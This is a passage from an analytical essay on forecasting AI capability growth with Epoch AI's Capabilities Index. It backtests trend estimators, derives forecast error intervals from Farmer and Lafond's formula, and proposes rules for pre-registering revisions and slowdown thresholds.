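A gain of 0 gives the long average, and a gain of 1 gives the past year's growth. The gain is similar to the Kalman gain but simpler. The table uses a gain of one half for the middle option. All figures are in ECI points per year.

| | June 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year's growth | 3.8 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
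| Average since March 2023 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Gain of one half | 3.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Rate that followed, to September 2026 | 16.3 | 13.6 | 14.9 |
| Rate that followed, to November 2026 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 19.1 |

The September outcomes use GPT-6 Astra's score of 166. In June 2024, the best score had barely risen for more than a year, and the past year's growth was far too low as a forecast. After the jump that came with reasoning models, it was too high by 2.8 points a year in December 2024 and by 5.1 in August 2025. The long average was too low on all three dates. A gain of one half also failed in June 2024, but it came within a point of the outcome on the other two dates.

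Two months later, the pattern had mostly disappeared. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the model's release date as 9 November. With Fable 5.2 as the endpoint, the estimate from the past year's growth was almost exactly right in December 2024 and only 0.9 points too high in August 2025. The half-gain estimate was about four points too low on both dates.

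The result is fragile. Between September and November 2026, one new model raised the gain that would have given a perfect forecast from 0.6 to 1.0 for the December 2024 forecast and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the August 2025 one. The change was this large partly because all three outcome periods end on the same day, so a high final score raises all three outcomes.

The gain of one half was also chosen after the September outcomes were known, when anyone could find a gain that fit them. Todd's halfway forecasts, which he made in advance, are a fairer test of the idea, and they were too low.

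In June 2024, both growth rates were below 4 points a year, so no gain between 0 and 1 would have helped. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later, so a forecaster in June had no data on them. Epoch AI now fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning training, and gets 14 points a year for those with it and 6 for those without.

### The same test with one-year windows

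Using fixed dates and a fixed horizon removes some of these problems. The next table uses the best score at the end of each quarter and compares each forecast with growth over the following twelve months.

| Forecast date | Past year's growth | Average since March 2023 | Gain of one half | Growth in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| June 2024 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 17.5 |
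| September 2024 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| December 2024 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| March 2025 | 18.1 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| June 2025 | 17.5 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| September 2025 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 16.0 |

Forecasts based on the past year's growth were too low until late 2024, too high for the next three quarters, and then too low again. Their average absolute error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the long average and 6.2 for the half gain. The difference between 6.8 and 6.2 is much too small to justify choosing one rule over the other. A constant forecast of 15 would have missed by only 1.7 points on average, but nobody in early 2024 had a reason to choose that number.

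Regressing the next year's growth on the past year's gives a slope of −0.24, but this is weaker evidence of regression to the mean than it appears because the windows overlap. The jump of late 2024 counts as future growth for the early forecasts and past growth for the later ones, which lowers the slope whatever the underlying process. The table spans three and a half years, so it contains only about three separate years of growth.

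The slow growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the best score could have risen by nine points over that period or not at all. None of these are true real-time estimates either, because the ECI didn't exist until 2025 and its scores for 2023 and 2024 draw on benchmarks that hadn't been built at the time. A forecaster then would have had noisier data, so the real errors would probably have been larger.

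The backtest is evidence against the long average. Measured against the latest outcomes, the average was too low on all ten forecast dates, and by more than four points on nine of them. The backtest can't show how much faster than the average a forecaster should have expected growth to be.

### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

If the data can't identify the best growth rate, a forecaster can still estimate how wrong a reasonable one is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated this error for technologies whose costs fall roughly exponentially. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock with a permanent effect.

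The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Her forecast then goes wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add up, which contributes τ times the variance of a single shock. Her estimate of the drift is also off by some amount, and that mistake repeats every year. The variance of the estimated drift is the shock variance divided by m, and repeating the mistake τ times multiplies its variance by τ². In the simplest version, where shocks are independent:

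error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of a yearly shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend growth rate from five yearly changes, the typical forecast error is 1.1K at one year, 3.2K at five years and 5.5K at ten. If the forecaster knew the trend growth rate exactly, the typical ten-year error would be 3.2K. So over long horizons, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend growth rate.

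The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. With m changes, this multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is 1.3 with ten changes and 2 with five. The ECI has only three complete yearly changes, and with three the factor is infinite, because three changes can happen to be nearly equal and make the forecaster think the series is far steadier than it is.

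Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available by then, and recorded the errors. Then they rescaled each error by the technology's volatility and by the spread that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors should follow one distribution across all technologies and horizons. They report that the errors fit this pattern well. Their full model lets part of one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes long-range errors larger than the simple formula implies.

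A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares this method with one that predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Forecasters therefore shouldn't become much more confident when a time trend and a trend in some input give the same answer, because if one is wrong, the other probably is too. This applies to the AI forecasters who were reassured when several extrapolations gave similar dates.

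These results also supply part of the comparison group that AI otherwise lacks. Technologies improve at very different rates, so their average growth rate is useless as a forecast for AI. But their forecast errors seem to grow with the horizon in a similar way once volatility is taken into account. The 53 technologies can therefore help set the width of a forecast interval for AI, but not its centre. This assumes that AI behaves like the technologies in the sample, which may not be representative because people presumably collected long cost records mainly for technologies that turned out to matter.

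### What the intervals look like for the ECI

Quarterly changes give the formula more data than yearly ones. In the eight quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2026, the best ECI score rose by an average of 4.1 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The next table starts from the best score in June 2026, 162.5, and applies the simple version of the formula. The intervals account for the uncertainty in estimating K.

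| End of | Central forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 166.5 | 163–170 |
| December 2026 | 170.6 | 166–176 |
| June 2027 | 178.7 | 171–187 |
| June 2029 | 211.2 | 194–229 |

Astra's 166 in September was close to the central forecast. Fable 5.2's 174 was high for November but is inside the interval for the end of December.

The three-year interval is about 35 points wide. If five points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the interval runs from about 75-fold to 10,000-fold growth over three years. Even this interval is probably too narrow. If each quarter's shock were followed by another half as large in the next quarter, the long-range intervals would be about a third wider.

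The formula also treats the start date as fixed. Starting in mid-2024 leaves out the slow year after GPT-4, which makes sense if the trend break that Epoch AI identified in April 2024 was real. Using all 13 quarterly changes since March 2023 lowers the central forecast for June 2027 to 173.7, with an interval from 164 to 183. Fable 5.2 reached that central value more than seven months before June 2027.

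From the five quarterly changes available in June 2024, three of them zero, the formula would have given a 90% interval of 124 to 142 for June 2025. The actual score was 147.5, and the formula gave about a 1% chance of a score that high. A year later, with nine changes that included the jump, the interval was 145 to 169, and the outcome of 162.5 fell inside it. The lower end allowed the best score to fall, which can happen only if scores are re-estimated. The formula was therefore overconfident before its data included a large surprise and rather imprecise afterwards.

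Epoch AI's own prediction interval for the end of 2026 is 166 to 176, the same as in the table. But Epoch's method assumes that record scores scatter around a fixed straight line, so an unusually high score has little effect on the forecast for the next one. The line gives an expected score of 170 for 1 January 2027, which is below the record of 174 that Fable 5.2 had already set. A random walk would continue growth from that record. The two methods give similar forecasts for the next few months, but their forecasts would differ considerably after an unexpected score.

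Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line, or five months ahead of it, and almost exactly at the upper limit of the interval for its release date. A single result at the limit isn't enough to show that growth has sped up again.

### How AI data differ from national accounts

Economists developed their trend estimators for long, regular series such as GDP. Stock and Watson had 195 quarters. The ECI has only 14 quarter-end values up to June 2026, which is too few for some standard methods. Hamilton's regression, for example, would have three usable observations to estimate five coefficients. The HP filter can still be computed, but at the usual λ of 1,600 its trend over 14 quarters is nearly a straight line, so it has the same weakness as the long average.

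Adding more models doesn't solve this. The index covers about 200 models, but ten released in the same month mostly provide information about that month. Extending the series further back helps a little. For its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI added an older result for GPT-3.5, which took the series back to March 2022.

GDP can fall, but a series of record scores can only rise or stay flat. A weak quarter appears as zero growth, however weak it was, and a lucky score stays in the series until another model beats it. In July 2026 four models were within 1.5 points of each other: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If they were equally capable and their errors were independent, with the spread that Epoch AI's intervals imply, the highest of the four measured scores would be about 2 points too high on average. This bias was smaller in 2023, when GPT-4 had no close rival.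 As more companies reach the frontier, the best score rises slightly even if the models are no better. Two points over three years is small next to a rise of 36, but it is half of one quarter's growth, which matters when judging the latest few months.

Statistics offices publish GDP on a schedule, but AI models set new records on the index at irregular intervals. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and according to Epoch AI no later model has led for a third as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were only 16 days apart. An estimator that updates once per model would treat a two-week rise like a one-year rise, so its expected growth and noise must both depend on the time elapsed.

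Because models are released at irregular intervals, yearly growth rates can also jump when the best score hasn't changed. On 16 December 2025, the best score was 18.4 points higher than a year earlier. The next day, the best score was the same, but the yearly gain fell to 12.4 points because the comparison was now with o1, which had scored much higher than earlier models. Economists call this a base effect. A forecaster who used the past year's growth would have cut her estimate by a third overnight.

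The biggest difference from economic data is probably that gains in AI usually last, because a better training method stays available to every later model. An estimator that assumes fast growth is part of a temporary business cycle would forecast unusually slow growth afterward, but growth is more likely to return to its earlier rate, starting from a higher level.

Epoch AI also fits all scores together, so adding a benchmark or model can change the scores of older models. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead, ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for it and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table to 153.1. At the recent pace, 1.5 points is more than a month of progress, so comparing scores from different editions can create apparent growth or hide real growth. The backtest above has this flaw, because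 the scores for Astra and Fable 5.2 come from later publications than the rest.

The anchor scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, so growth in the year to August 2025 is 20.0 points by definition. If later evidence showed that GPT-5 was a smaller improvement than people thought, that figure would stay at 20.0 and the score gaps between other models would widen instead. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchors, which would change the units of every published forecast.

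Finally, the public series leaves out unreleased models, which are the main reason METR's figure for Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the company's own. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's study, Anthropic's index grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has grown by about 29 a year since. Adding other companies' models lowers the speed-up from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. METR thinks this could be because Anthropic was catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth, or because earlier models from other companies were more closely tuned to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

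An estimator that uses only public data measures released models, which can lag behind research by months. A company that holds a model back makes growth look slower, and then faster when the model comes out. Internal data would shorten the lag, but mixing internal models from one company with released models from others would distort the comparison.

### Deliberate pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their training work during 2026 because of safety concerns. A trend estimator would treat any resulting gap in the data as noise or as evidence of slower growth, and either would be a mistake because the cause and dates of the suspensions are known from other sources.

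Economists had a similar problem with the pandemic. Monthly data for spring 2020 contained changes many times larger than any in the previous decades, and a model that treated them as ordinary could produce absurd estimates. *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, by Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, lets the typical size of a shock jump in March 2020 and then decline gradually, so the extreme months have less influence on the estimated relationships. The paper finds that dropping those months may be acceptable for estimating the relationships but makes forecasts far too confident, because doing so removes the evidence that such shocks happen.

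The same approach would work for a pause in training, although the effect is much smaller. At 14 points a year, a four-week delay to the whole frontier would lower its ECI score by about 1.1 points, which is less than the error in a single score. Nobody could measure the effect of such a pause from the ECI, but a forecaster can still keep it from distorting her estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score rises by 4 points a quarter and a pause pushes one release past the end of a quarter. Measured growth is 1 point in that quarter and 7 in the next. A forecaster who updates each quarter with a gain of one half lowers her estimate from 4 to 2.5 and then raises it to 4.75. Her estimate of yearly growth goes from 16 points to 10 and then to 19, although the trend never changed. If she assumes much noisier data for those two quarters, her gain is lower and the estimate hardly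 moves. Her interval for the period should be wider.

The analogy is imperfect because fast AI progress makes pauses in training more likely, whereas fast economic growth didn't cause the virus to spread. Companies pause training because their models have become more capable or have done something dangerous. A forecaster who discards every period with a pause may therefore be discarding the quarters that tend to follow booms, which are the ones she most needs to learn what happens after a boom.

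Researchers can continue to run small experiments or improve their tools while a large training run is paused, so they may recover some of the lost time. If companies keep pausing, or governments require them to, slower growth becomes part of the trend that a forecaster has to predict. It then makes sense for her to publish two forecasts, one that assumes no further pauses and one for what she expects to happen. With only one forecast, readers couldn't tell whether she missed a date because she misjudged the technology or the politics.

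### A procedure for revising the trend

None of these problems has a complete solution, but a forecaster can make her revisions much easier to check. The simplest step is to save every edition of the data, with its date, uncertainty intervals, underlying benchmarks and two anchor scores. Orphanides and van Norden could measure real-time errors only because old editions of US output data still existed. Epoch AI lets readers download the exact data behind its analysis of the ECI trend, so anyone can start an archive now. With each forecast, the forecaster should state which edition she used and which edition will decide the outcome.

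The forecaster can then run several estimators on past dates, as in the tables above, after fixing the dates and the horizon in advance. With so few independent years, the results are better for rejecting bad rules than for choosing the best one. The long average clearly fails, but the past year's growth and the half gain both remain plausible. She should repeat the comparison as new outcomes arrive instead of switching to whichever rule did best last time.

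The forecaster should then publish the gain and the interval with the forecast. The choice of gain mattered a great deal in November 2026, because the best score had risen by 23.7 points in the year to Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2, compared with an average of 13.1 points a year since March 2023.

| Gain | Growth rate | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 187 |
| One half | 18.4 | 192 |
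| 1 | 23.7 | 198 |

Two forecasters who predict 187 and 198 may agree about every score and differ only in the gain they use. The past year's growth of 23.7 also includes a large base effect. If no model beats 174 before 11 December, that growth will drop to 18.9, because the comparison will then be with GPT-5.2 Pro. A forecaster who has published her rule can show that the arithmetic caused the change, so readers don't assume she changed her mind about AI.

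The last step is to define a slowdown in advance. One possible rule uses the growth and volatility of the eight quarters to mid-2026. From a starting score of 174, these imply a score of about 190 in November 2027 and a 5% chance of a score below 182. The forecaster could therefore announce that she will call a score below 182 a slowdown and a score above 198 an acceleration.

This rule would miss many slowdowns. If growth halved immediately, the expected score in November 2027 would be almost exactly the threshold of 182, so she would detect the change only about half the time. Waiting two years, with the threshold set in the same way, would raise that to about 70%. A higher threshold would catch more slowdowns but cause more false alarms. Checking every quarter and reporting the first low result would also cause more false alarms, so the rule needs a fixed date.

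Forecasters should also settle the details beforehand. Both scores should come from the same edition of the index. If a pause delays the leading models by six weeks, the deadline should be extended by six weeks. Because Fable 5.2's score may be partly luck, a result just below the threshold should count only if a differently built measure, such as METR's newer evaluations, also shows slower growth.

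Growth in the ECI could slow without a slowdown in useful work, or the reverse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A forecaster who cares mainly about useful work should set a separate threshold for it.
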